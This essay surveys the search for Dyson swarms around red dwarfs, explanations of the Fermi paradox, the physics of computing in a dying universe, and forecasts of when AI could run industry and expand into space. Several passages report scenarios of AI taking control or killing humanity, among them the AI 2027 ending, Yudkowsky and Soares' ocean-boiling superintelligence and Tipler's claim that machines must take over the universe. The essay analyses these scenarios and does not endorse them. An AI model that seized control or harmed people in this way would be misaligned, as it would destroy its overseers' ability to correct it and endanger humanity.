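Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, searches for swarms around single stars. In 2024 it selected seven candidates from about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. All seven were red dwarfs that seemed to give off excess infrared light equal to 7 to 17 percent of their total output. In *Project Hephaistos III*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found that the stars themselves were ordinary. Stars with this much warm dust are usually young, but those whose spectra they took showed no signs of youth. They also added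 three similar stars that had been too faint in the infrared for the original search.

Other astronomers suspected that the infrared came from distant galaxies that happened to lie behind the stars. WISE's images are too blurred at the relevant wavelengths to separate objects a few arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven candidates, A, B and G. Sharper radio images in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025) showed that the source near G was a black hole pulling in matter at the centre of a background galaxy.

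*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the infrared light came from each star's position. It found clear contamination for candidates B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and marginal evidence for E, F, H and J. Only candidates D and I looked uncontaminated.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos IV*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe stars D and E and found a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from each. The stars themselves had no detectable infrared excess, which settled both cases. Because D had passed the earlier check, the fact that star I also passed it is only weak evidence that anything unusual is there.

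Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the 2024 search underestimated this problem. The search put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying close enough behind any one star at about 1 in 80,000, and applied it only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three false alarms. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy lay behind them. Applied to all five million stars, the same chance gives about 60 coincidences, though other checks would have removed many of them.

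The search covered roughly one in 20,000 of the Milky Way's stars. It included only stars visible in ordinary light, so it would have missed any star that a swarm hid completely.

### What could keep the galaxies empty?

The "Great Filter" is Hanson's name for whatever prevents lifeless matter from becoming an expanding civilisation. If the main obstacle is the origin of life, humanity has already passed it, and the lack of visible civilisations is no reason to doubt that an AI from Earth could expand. If the obstacle comes later, it may stop us too.

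The simplest explanation is that life or intelligence is extremely rare. Scientists know so little about how often civilisations arise that Olson and Ord consider rates spanning 110 orders of magnitude, treating each order of magnitude as equally plausible before looking at the evidence. For about 97 of those, there would be less than one other civilisation in the whole region from which light could have reached us. Given that ignorance, an empty sky should not be surprising, although the range reflects how little we know about biology and doesn't show that we are alone.

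If civilisations are common, perhaps they don't last. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, suppose that the Milky Way has a million Earth-like planets and that every one produces a technological civilisation at some point in five billion years. For an average of no more than one to exist at a time, they must last no longer than about 5,000 years. If only one planet in a thousand produces a civilisation, the limit rises to five million years.

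Rahvar and Rouhani list AI among the things that might end a civilisation, and Garrett has proposed that AI is the Great Filter. But AI destroying civilisations would explain the silence only if the AI also failed to expand. Any reasons a superintelligence had for wanting matter and energy would remain after it destroyed its makers, and astronomers could not tell its Dyson swarm from one built by living beings. If AI destroyed 10,000 civilisations and only one in a thousand of those AIs expanded, there would still be ten expansions.

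AI could explain the silence if it usually killed its makers before machines could run mines, power stations and chip factories without human help. People might use it to design a pathogen, or it might take control too early. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, places the main obstacle before AI can maintain and extend an industry in space, not merely before superintelligence. For this to explain the silence, almost every civilisation would have to fail before reaching that point. The silence is therefore evidence against many civilisations building AIs that take over and expand, but it can't show whether the civilisations or the expanding AIs are missing.

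Corbet proposes that technology levels off. On this view, the Milky Way contains perhaps 100,000 civilisations, none vastly more advanced than ours. Corbet points to signs of a slowdown on Earth: new papers and patents disrupt their fields less than they used to, computer chips are improving more slowly, and Americans use less energy per person than in 1979. But these trends cover only a few decades in one civilisation. To explain the empty sky, technology would also have to stop at a fairly low level, because a Dyson swarm needs no new physics and bacteria show that self-replication is possible.

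Corbet adds that civilisations may lack a motive. They might get bored after finding enough others much like themselves, and they might fear that self-copying probes would turn on them. Corbet concedes that the argument is weakest in needing every civilisation in the galaxy to refrain, or enough of them that the rest lose interest. Hanson and colleagues' model indicates how rare expansion would have to be. For us to expect even one other civilisation active in the Milky Way today, if such civilisations last a million years, there would have to be more than ten million quiet civilisations for every grabby one. For us to expect 100,000 active civilisations, the ratio would have to be over a trillion to one.

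Ivliev thinks AIs do expand, but quietly. An AI that cared about survival would want backups in case of disaster at home, but would have no use for conquest or prestige. Universe Today describes each backup as a 10-kilogram probe that travels at 1 percent of light speed and carries a civilisation's knowledge and perhaps some biological material. Launching one would take about 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules, which a large power station generates in half a day. The AI would restrict copying so that the probes never consumed whole star systems. Others have suggested that civilisations are saving their energy until the universe is colder.

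Quiet expansion is consistent with every search so far, since none could detect a few kilograms of machinery beside another star. But a single civilisation that expanded less quietly could take all the matter the others left alone, and the same problem applies to Smart's inward-turning minds. Ivliev also argues that if backups take so few resources to send and none has turned up near Earth, either humanity is among the first to get this far or few civilisations survive long enough to send them. The search for such backups has hardly begun, though, and one in the solar system could be very difficult to find.

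## What happens to a converted universe in the end?

An AI that had converted everything within its reach would have a finite supply of fuel, and the expansion of space would stop it from fetching more. The universe around it would also be running down. Without intervention, this ends in heat death, a state with no usable energy differences.

In *A Dying Universe* (1996), Adams and Laughlin calculated what happens on the way there. They wrote shortly before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, but the acceleration makes little difference inside a galaxy. The date for the coldest sky comes from *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017).

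| Years from now | Without engineers | What machines could do |
|---|---|---|
| 100–150 billion | Every other group of galaxies recedes out of reach | Bring stars or fuel home first |
| 1.4 trillion | Space reaches its lowest temperature | Erase bits with the least possible energy |
| 100 trillion | Gas runs out and the last ordinary stars die | Ration the hydrogen |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | Galaxies fling most of their dead stars into empty space | Collect the dead stars |
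| 10<sup>34</sup> or later | Protons may decay, which would dissolve planets and dead stars | Use the matter earlier, or drop it into black holes |
| 10<sup>67</sup> | Black holes as heavy as the Sun evaporate | Live on their radiation |
| about 10<sup>100</sup> | The largest black holes evaporate | Nothing known |

Dead stars might still supply power. If dark matter consists of particles that destroy one another when they meet, burnt-out stars would capture some of them and stay slightly warm. Adams and Laughlin estimate each star's output at a trillionth of the Sun's, which is still 20 times humanity's present power use. An AI would have to keep each star inside its galaxy, where most of the dark matter is.

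Nobody has seen a proton decay. Experiments show that protons last at least 10<sup>34</sup> years on average, and Adams and Laughlin find that the simplest kind of decay could take up to 10<sup>49</sup> years. Even if protons last for ever, solid objects slowly lose their shape, and computronium would need repairs long before 10<sup>65</sup> years had passed. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, calculated that atoms in a cold solid slip past one another, so that any rock will have flowed into a ball like a liquid by that time.

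### Saving fuel

The Sun will turn less than 0.1 percent of its mass into light during its life. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that an AI able to turn any matter into energy would have little reason to put the stars out, because nearly all their mass would remain after they burned out.

An AI that could get energy only from fusion would lose much more by waiting, because hydrogen releases most of its fusion energy when it becomes helium. It could take large stars apart and make small ones from the gas. Adams and Laughlin found that stars below about a quarter of the Sun's mass keep mixing their gas and can burn nearly all their hydrogen, while the Sun burns mainly the hydrogen in its core. Ten stars with a tenth of the Sun's mass would together produce about 1 percent of the Sun's power for roughly a thousand times as long, which is ten times the energy. Lifting the gas out of the Sun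 would take as much energy as the Sun emits in about 30 million years.

Black holes would be an AI's last source of energy. It could get some energy from matter falling into them, and later collect the rest as Hawking radiation, the faint glow through which black holes slowly evaporate. For the next 520 billion years, the largest black holes will be colder than the background radiation that fills space, so the AI could also dump waste heat into them.

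A black hole with the Sun's mass emits only 9 × 10<sup>-29</sup> watts. If a computer using that power could spread its waste heat over a sphere one light-year in radius, it would run at about 3 × 10<sup>-14</sup> K and could erase about 270 million bits a second. That is far slower than a present-day chip, but over 10<sup>67</sup> years it would erase about 10<sup>83</sup> bits. All the light the Sun emits in its lifetime, used at 300 K, would be enough to erase about 4 × 10<sup>64</sup>. If protons decay, however, no atoms will be left to build such a computer. The AI would then have to extract its energy sooner, for example by making much smaller black holes, which are hotter and brighter, and feeding them.

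### Bringing stars home

In *Life Versus Dark Energy*, Hooper (2018) proposes collecting stars before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. Ships would travel out at up to a tenth of the speed of light, build a Dyson swarm around each star and use the star's energy to push it home. A Sun-like star whose entire output went into accelerating it would reach 1.2 percent of the speed of light after a billion years. The best targets have between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass, since heavier stars would burn out on the way and lighter ones produce too little power to overcome the expansion.

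Hooper finds that this could bring in stars from up to 65 megaparsecs (210 million light-years) away. In 30 billion years, the Local Group would then have several thousand times as much starlight as it otherwise would.

Hooper does not specify how the civilisation would design the engine. If mirrors sent a Sun-like star's light out in one direction, the star would reach only 0.007 percent of light speed in a billion years. To go faster, the star would have to throw out gas, which also carries off energy. If it threw out a tenth of its mass at a steady speed, only about a tenth of the energy would go into the star's motion, and the star would travel at a third of the speed Hooper assumes. At that speed, the civilisation would probably lose some of the farthest stars.

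Sandberg and colleagues make a more extreme estimate, assuming perfect rockets that use light as exhaust and can burn any kind of matter. After allowing for the time to reach distant places, they find that an AI could bring home about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, a region 50 megaparsecs in radius. If the rockets couldn't burn thin gas or dark matter, the AI could bring home only about a hundredth as much.

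Even with perfect rockets, an AI could bring home only 7.7 percent of the reachable mass. If it didn't care where its computing took place, it could use far more by leaving the matter where it was. Fetching matter makes sense mainly for an AI that has goals at home or needs all its parts to stay in contact.

### Changing the expansion itself

If civilisations turned enough matter into radiation, they would change how the universe expands. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, models civilisations that appear at random, spread at a large fraction of light speed and convert 1 to 5 percent of all matter into radiation, perhaps by using small black holes. Olson assumes they can't control dark matter, which makes up about five-sixths of all matter, so converting 5 percent of the total would use up roughly a third of all ordinary matter.

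In general relativity, pressure adds to gravity. The pull that slows expansion depends on *ρ* + 3*p*, where *ρ* is the density of energy and *p* is its pressure. Cold matter has almost no pressure, but for radiation *p* is a third of *ρ*, so converting matter into radiation doubles the pull of the same energy. The effect is temporary because expansion thins out radiation faster than matter, and dark energy soon outweighs both.

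In Olson's middle scenario, civilisations can use 2.5 percent of matter and burn half of what they have left every 10 billion years. This leaves galaxies about one part in 10,000 closer together than they would otherwise have been. In the other scenarios, the change ranges from one part in 100,000 to nearly one in 1,000. Olson calls this a significant influence on the universe. It might be measurable, but it is far too small to stop galaxies from receding out of reach.

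### Can thinking go on for ever?

Dyson argued in 1979 that a society could think an infinite number of thoughts with finite energy. He assumed that a mind depends on its structure and not on what it is made of, and that a suitably redesigned copy of a creature could live at any temperature. At half the temperature, the copy would think half as fast and use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half the energy.

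The difficulty is getting rid of heat. As a creature cools, its heat output falls with the square of its temperature, but the maximum output of a radiator with a fixed number of electrons falls with the cube. Below a certain temperature, the creature would produce heat faster than it could lose it. Dyson's solution was for the society to hibernate for longer and longer periods while its radiators kept working.

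In Dyson's example, the temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall as *t*<sup>−3/8</sup>, where *t* is the age of the universe. The total amount of thought then grows without limit, as *t*<sup>1/4</sup>, while the energy still needed shrinks as *t*<sup>−1/8</sup>. Each time the universe became 256 times older, the society's total number of thoughts would quadruple and its remaining energy would halve. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live forever on the energy the Sun radiates in eight hours.

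Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, replied that this can't work if expansion keeps accelerating. Such a universe has a horizon that no signal can cross, and the horizon fills space with extremely faint radiation, much as a black hole does. Sandberg and colleagues put the radiation's temperature at 2.67 × 10<sup>-30</sup> K. Refrigeration can't get around this minimum, so erasing a bit takes at least about 2.6 × 10<sup>-53</sup> joules. Finite fuel therefore allows only a finite number of erasures, though turning the whole mass of the Earth into energy would provide enough for about 2 × 10<sup>94</sup>.

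Krauss and Starkman also argue that thought must end in a universe that expands without accelerating. A hibernating society needs an alarm clock, and every clock eventually breaks. Spare clocks would help, but the society would need ever more of them, as with backup copies, and it has a limited amount of matter. A mind made of finite matter also has a finite memory, so it must eventually either erase something or repeat itself. Krauss and Starkman allow that endlessly reshuffling the same data might be possible, but they don't count it as life.

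*The Beginning and the End* recounts Dyson's later reply that this applies to digital minds and that an analogue one might escape it. He had already suggested in the 1979 paper that a society could store memories in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which it could measure ever more finely as the universe grew. Nobody knows how to build a mind that way. The temperature limit is the stronger objection because it depends only on dark energy staying constant, not on any theory of the mind.

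### Would it be worth waiting?

If erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder universe, an AI might do better to save its fuel for later. The sky is at 2.7 K today and will eventually be about 10<sup>30</sup> times colder, so the same energy could erase up to 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits. Sandberg and colleagues use this to explain why we see no alien civilisations. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through the hot season, is that early civilisations have already taken what they want and are now waiting for the universe to cool.

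An AI could not get the full gain in practice, because at 10<sup>-30</sup> K a computer as large as a supercluster would need 10<sup>17</sup> years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues think 10<sup>-8</sup> K is more realistic, which reduces the gain to a factor of about 300 million. If proton decay left the AI only 10<sup>33</sup> years, it would have to work faster and therefore hotter, and the gain would fall to a factor of about 350,000.

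Sandberg and colleagues expect sleeping civilisations to prevent waste. For example, a civilisation might add dust to gas clouds so that they form small stars instead of heavy ones that collapse into black holes. Galaxies it controlled would then have few bright blue stars, but such stars are common in nearby spiral galaxies.

The physics behind the hypothesis has a more serious problem. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a computer uses up negentropy, a measure of how far its surroundings are from equilibrium, rather than energy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the sky.

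Suppose an AI has a hot tank and a cold tank. An engine running between them can power the erasure of bits, and the waste heat can go into the cold tank. This works until both tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on how far apart the tanks' temperatures were at the start, so the AI gains nothing by waiting for the sky to cool. But it loses something if it lets the waste heat escape into space, as an ordinary Dyson swarm would.

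Waiting becomes worthwhile only when the AI controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to one temperature. Until then, the cooling of the sky is a further reason to expand, because even lukewarm, inert matter will one day be warmer than its surroundings. Suppose the AI has reached that point and its matter is as warm as the sky. If it uses each slight temperature difference as soon as the sky cools, it can erase almost nothing in total. If it waits until the sky is a thousand times colder, it can erase about 1,000 × *C*/(*k* ln 2) bits, where *C* is the heat capacity of the matter.

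Bennett and colleagues seem to be right. Sandberg confirmed that they had fairly summarised the original argument, which treats all of a fuel's energy as if it could do useful work. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model is simple and leaves out, for instance, how slowly heat flows into a nearly empty sky. But their result makes sleeping aliens a poor explanation for the Fermi paradox. An AI that wanted to compute as much as possible would have no reason to sleep through the present era and would want to stop stars from radiating their light into space.

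### Predictions of a universe that wakes up

Dyson, Hooper and the aestivation authors ask what a civilisation could do. Two well-known writers went further and predicted what will happen.

Tipler, who had argued that humanity is alone, expected the universe to stop expanding and collapse. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* explains that, in his scenario, life would spread through the whole universe and draw energy from the collapse. Minds would think faster and faster as the end approached, so they would experience infinite time before a final state he called the Omega Point. Dyson had found that in a universe collapsing at the same rate in every direction, even infinite energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts. Tipler's scenario therefore needs machines to steer the collapse so that it is faster in some directions than in others, which would create usable temperature differences.

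In a dialogue with Kurzweil in Terasem Journals, Tipler said that the laws of physics require superintelligent machines to take over the universe. His argument depends on the universe eventually collapsing. In 1998 astronomers announced that its expansion was accelerating, which rules out both the collapse and Tipler's Omega Point unless dark energy one day reverses.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* predicts a last epoch in which "the universe wakes up" as intelligence spreads through its matter and energy. This prediction doesn't depend on the universe collapsing. In the dialogue, Kurzweil estimated that all the matter in the universe could perform 10<sup>90</sup> calculations per second. He estimated that converting it would take a few centuries if machines could get around the speed of light and billions of years if they couldn't.

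The slower version is consistent with known physics within the affectable universe. But most of the matter astronomers can observe lies outside that region and would never be converted. The converted part would not stay one mind, because its groups of galaxies would eventually lose contact with each other.

### Vacuum decay

All these plans assume that the laws of physics stay as they are. Stone feared that a distant settlement might trigger vacuum decay, but it could also happen by itself. Empty space may be like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill. In quantum mechanics, a tiny region of space can pass through the barrier holding it there, reach a lower-energy state, and grow into a bubble in which the constants of nature are different.

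Adams and Laughlin estimated how long vacuum decay might take. The chance of decay falls exponentially with a number called the action, which grows with the size of the barrier. Since the universe has survived so far, the action must be above about 530. Simple models allow values from less than 1 to about 30,000, so decay could come tomorrow or only after some 10<sup>10,000</sup> years. Later calculations based on the measured mass of the Higgs boson suggest a wait far longer than 10<sup>50</sup> years, unless unknown particles change the result.

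An AI could not stop a bubble or see it coming, because the bubble would arrive almost at the same time as its own light. Distance would be the only protection. If an AI had settled many groups of galaxies, no single bubble could destroy all its copies once the expansion of the universe had separated those groups, but no copy could ever find out whether the others had survived.

### If dark energy weakens

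The lowest temperature the sky can reach depends on the density of dark energy. If that density fell to a millionth of its present value and then stayed there, the minimum temperature would be a thousand times lower, and the same fuel could power a thousand times as many erasures. The horizon would also be a thousand times farther away, which would give an AI more time to collect matter.

If dark energy faded completely, as the DESI measurements leave possible, the minimum temperature would disappear and Dyson's schedule could work again as far as heat is concerned. Krauss and Starkman found that in this case the energy within a civilisation's horizon might grow without limit, but the civilisation could still collect only a finite amount, because matter thins out faster than any machine can extend its reach. That limit alone would not rule out Dyson's plan, which needs only finite energy,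 so the dispute would again be about the failure of clocks and the limits of finite memory.

*Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) surveys the possible futures and finds that life eventually ends in most of them, with or without dark energy. Krauss and Starkman mention one possible escape, creating a new universe and sending information into it, but call this vastly more speculative than anything else they discuss.

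## How likely do researchers think this is?

Few researchers who have calculated how to convert a planet or reach another galaxy have said how likely anyone is to do it. Armstrong and Sandberg studied flights between galaxies to sharpen the Fermi paradox, and assumed that humanity would want to go. Most writers who expect expansion, some within decades, start with a forecast about AI and then add the machines that such an AI might build.

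### From better AI to starships

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, gives one of the shortest timescales. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, Cotra argues that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two. Molecular nanotechnology, as Drexler proposed it, means machines that build things molecule by molecule.

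In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures progress towards that point by asking what would happen to an industry if all its human workers left. AI reaches "adequacy" when the industry could keep going at all, and "parity" when losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when output would rise without the people, as in chess, where a human partner now makes a computer play worse. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would then learn to run mines, power plants and chip factories. Once they reached supremacy there, people would have nothing useful to contribute to any physical project, including terraforming a planet.

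*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives dates for the first stage of matter conversion. In its darker ending, AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030, and by 2035 their robots have turned trillions of tons of planetary material into satellites around the Sun. That material would equal only about a hundred-millionth of Mercury's mass. The group has since added a note that they don't know when such AI will arrive.

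Yudkowsky and Soares go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their story ends with a superintelligence that boils the oceans to cool its machines, uses stars for fuel and meets aliens after hundreds of millions of years. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, they call this their best guess at what physics allows. They accept that the specific inventions are speculative, but find it easier to predict that a superintelligence would come close to the physical limits, just as a beginner at chess can predict that a grandmaster will win without predicting the moves. But the beginner knows what counts as winning, while nobody knows what a superintelligence would want or how many years of experiments it would need to get near those limits.

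William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought make the more modest claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They include the governance of space among the problems that people would then have to solve quickly. A century of progress at the usual pace might be enough for a first interstellar flight. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) quotes Garrett, who finds it conceivable that someone will send a lightweight craft to the nearest star before 2100. That craft would fly past without stopping, so it would be much simpler than a probe that lands and copies itself.

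Others are more confident about the distant future than about dates. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark describes an intelligence explosion as a sudden event after which technology levels off near the limits of physics. It is sudden compared with billions of years, so his argument works equally well if the process takes 500 years. In Cold Takes' *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky argues that humanity will probably be able to spread through the galaxy eventually, and that the ability to copy human minds could make this possible soon. Sandberg and Armstrong allow about three decades for dismantling Mercury, but don't predict when anyone will have the self-copying factories needed to start.

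Ord comes closest to giving a probability. In *The Precipice* (2020), he guesses that humanity has about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential, which for him includes reaching other stars. This is not an estimate of the chance of matter conversion, because people might fulfil their potential and leave most planets alone, and an AI that destroyed humanity might still expand into space.

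### Could machines run the whole supply chain?

Any AI that takes Mercury apart will need industry that can operate without people. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. In January 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. It would then keep growing until it approached physical limits, and she expects that growth would involve colonising space.

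In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debated that forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main reason is that robots spread slowly even after they work. Six years earlier he had visited a company whose sidewalk robots delivered lunch to students. They worked well and he expected to see them everywhere. The company has since grown, but the robots are still not everywhere. Humanoid robots have clumsier hands than people and break down more often. For most jobs it is cheaper to use a specialised machine for 99 percent of the work and a person for the rest. Lee also doubts that the machines would have enough knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished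 and left the equipment and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads.

Cotra replies that robots are limited more by their minds than by their bodies. AI companies want more chips, so they have a strong reason to train AIs to do the work of chip factories, and a sufficiently capable AI could learn the remaining tasks by trial and error. It might also make robots unnecessary by directing laboratory research into tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough intelligence would probably solve the problem eventually, but thinks the solution might require a new kind of technology and decades of work.

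They largely agree about what would settle the question: how many humanoid robots companies make, how well the robots' hands work, and how much the robots cost to buy and repair. Cotra would also like someone to count the people today's AI industry depends on. She guesses there are tens of millions.

The underlying disagreement is about economic history. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra said there is a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will differ from ours as much as ours does from that of hunter-gatherers. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’* summarises the two sides. People who expect slower change point out that new technologies have sustained economic growth of about 2 percent a year without accelerating it. Those who expect faster change reply that growth was only about 0.1 percent a year in 3000 BC,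 so it need not stay at 2 percent.

Lee's argument about the last 1 percent of the work is even stronger on Mercury than on Earth, because Mercury has no technicians. But the argument supports a delay much better than it supports "never". The two medians are about 40 years apart, and a delay of that length would hardly affect an expansion lasting billions of years, though it matters a great deal to people alive today.

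### Critics of the larger vision

The science writer Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that there is no good evidence that such futures will come about. He objects partly that their supporters extend exponential trends, although every exponential trend ends. This is a fair objection to Kurzweil, but it has less force against a plan to dismantle Mercury, which needs growth to last for only about 55 doublings, until the planet is used up. That plan depends on whether the growth can start and continue for that long.

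*The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of Becker's book, compares the hopes for AI with alchemy, which also promised wealth and eternal life and won the support of monarchs. The comparison is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone raising money for such a project, but it is weak evidence about whether a factory can copy itself, since people dreamed of flying for thousands of years before somebody managed it.

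Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects that Bostrom treats superintelligence as obviously possible without explaining how it would arise. Grba also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. The second objection doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument, in which the AI would seek control as a means to some other goal. The first objection is stronger, but progress in AI has made it less pressing than the question of what a superintelligence could build.

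The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith began *A City on Mars* (2023) as a book about how people would settle space, but became sceptical. They found that nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in low gravity, and that there is very little research on sealed ecosystems. Neither problem would affect robots. But their doubts about whether a small settlement could make everything it needs also apply to machines, and resemble Lee's doubts about supply chains.

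The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make war and other catastrophes more likely, and that people should hold back. The argument doesn't depend on space being too difficult to settle. Whether expansion would be good is a separate question from how likely it is, and Deudney's argument makes expansion less likely only if those who could launch the machines accept it.

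Experts have criticized molecular nanotechnology for longer. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that a machine could not place atoms one at a time. He said its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit where the reaction happens, and the atoms they moved would stick to them. Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without fingers. Smalley replied that these work in water, which restricts what they can make. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council found that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate Drexler's manufacturing systems would be, and recommended experiments.

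Yudkowsky and Soares point to research on artificial ribosomes as a start. Even if Smalley was right about dry, rigid machines, an AI could use biology or much larger, ordinary factories. Its replicators might then weigh closer to 500 tonnes than 30 grams, which would slow the launches but not prevent them.

### How hard would the inventions be?

JS Denain and Anson Ho think both sides have neglected this question. Their July 2026 essay, published in Epoch AI's newsletter but presenting only their own views, splits the argument for starships within a few years into two claims. The first is that AIs will improve very quickly once they do all AI research, which Denain and Ho have studied and find quite plausible. The second is that enough brilliant AIs could then invent almost anything in a couple of years. Hardly anyone has studied the second claim, although some inventions are obviously harder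 than others, and the same number of workers would take longer to make a nuclear weapon than an axe.

They propose studying it by first choosing one exactly defined technology, such as a probe that lands near another star, copies itself from local material and sends the copies on at a large fraction of light speed. A researcher would then state assumptions about the AI, including how many copies of it are running, how fast they think, how much computing power each one needs and what machines they control. Finally, the researcher would estimate how long the invention would take, or what resources it would need, and see how the answer changes with the assumptions.

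*The future will be weirder than that* assumes that people would develop self-replicating probes within 500 years, and estimates that superhuman AI working 100 times faster could do it in about five. That would be right if all the work were thinking, but some of it may be experiments that can't run any faster, such as waiting to see whether a part wears out. If such experiments made up a tenth of the 500 years, they would still take 50 years, and the thinking would take another four and a half. If they made up only a hundredth, the total would be about ten years. The estimate therefore depends mostly on what fraction of the time goes into these experiments, which nobody has estimated.

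Denain and Ho consider whether other work already fills the gap. Economists have modelled how AI might affect economic output, but even a hundredfold increase in output would not show whether starships exist. Others note that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly, but factories may not multiply as flies do. Exploratory engineering comes closest, but apart from Binder's work on solar power, it usually leaves out AI.

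They answer the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by saying that researchers can model something weaker. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop molecular nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. But if the expert-level AIs failed, a superintelligence might still succeed, so the method can support a short timescale much better than it can rule one out. A failure would still be useful, because it would show which abilities the forecast depends on.

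### The record of exploratory engineering

Denain and Ho defend exploratory engineering with two successes. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. He used the low-speed version of the rocket equation, in which the ratio of starting mass to final mass is *e*<sup>Δ*v*/*u*</sup>, where Δ*v* is the rocket's change in speed and *u* is its exhaust speed. Escaping Earth's gravity takes a change in speed of about 11.2 kilometres a second. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of around 4.5 kilometres a second, so the rocket must start about 12 times as heavy as it finishes, not counting air resistance and other losses. Simple gunpowder rockets have an exhaust speed of about 1 kilometre a second, which would raise the ratio to more than 70,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore identify the right fuel decades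 before anyone was able to build the engine.

Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio and telephone signals through three satellites that stay above fixed points on the equator, about 19 years before the first such satellite. He was right about the orbits, but he expected the stations to need crews, partly to replace burnt-out radio valves. Transistors removed that need, so the real equipment was easier to use than he expected.

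Denain and Ho admit in their Epoch AI essay that they picked these examples to make their point, and that a list of all such attempts might look much less encouraging. Three other cases suggest that it would. In 1960 the physicist Robert Bussard proposed a starship that would scoop up hydrogen between the stars and fuse it as fuel. Engineers later calculated that a magnetic scoop would create more drag than the engine could overcome, which led them to the magnetic sail, a device for slowing a spacecraft. In *The Mars Project* (1952), the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun planned an expedition of ten ships and 70 people. He gave the landing craft wings, but a space probe found in 1965 that the Martian air was much too thin for them. Engineers could have redesigned the craft, but governments never paid for the journey. Drexler published a detailed technical case for molecular manufacturing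 in 1992, but nobody has yet built the general-purpose assembler it describes.

Someone chose these three failures and two successes, so neither group is a random sample, but the failures do suggest where to be careful. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke relied on well-tested laws of motion and needed few other facts. Von Braun needed to know what Mars was like, and Drexler needed parts that nobody had made. Dyson's estimate of the energy needed to dismantle Jupiter resembles Tsiolkovsky's work, while a 30-gram replicator that still works after a billion years is much more like Drexler's assembler. Von Braun's Mars expedition also suggests that a project can be possible, or nearly so, and still not happen in 70 years for lack of motive.

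### What forecasters have been asked

Surveys about AI are now fairly good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, also gave 80 percent and expected it in 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 percent by the 50 percent chance that AGI would then arrive by 2050 gives roughly a 40 percent chance by that year.

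The panel also estimated how important AI would be by 2040. Experts gave an 11 percent chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave 8.5 percent. Both groups thought AI was more likely to matter about as much as electricity.

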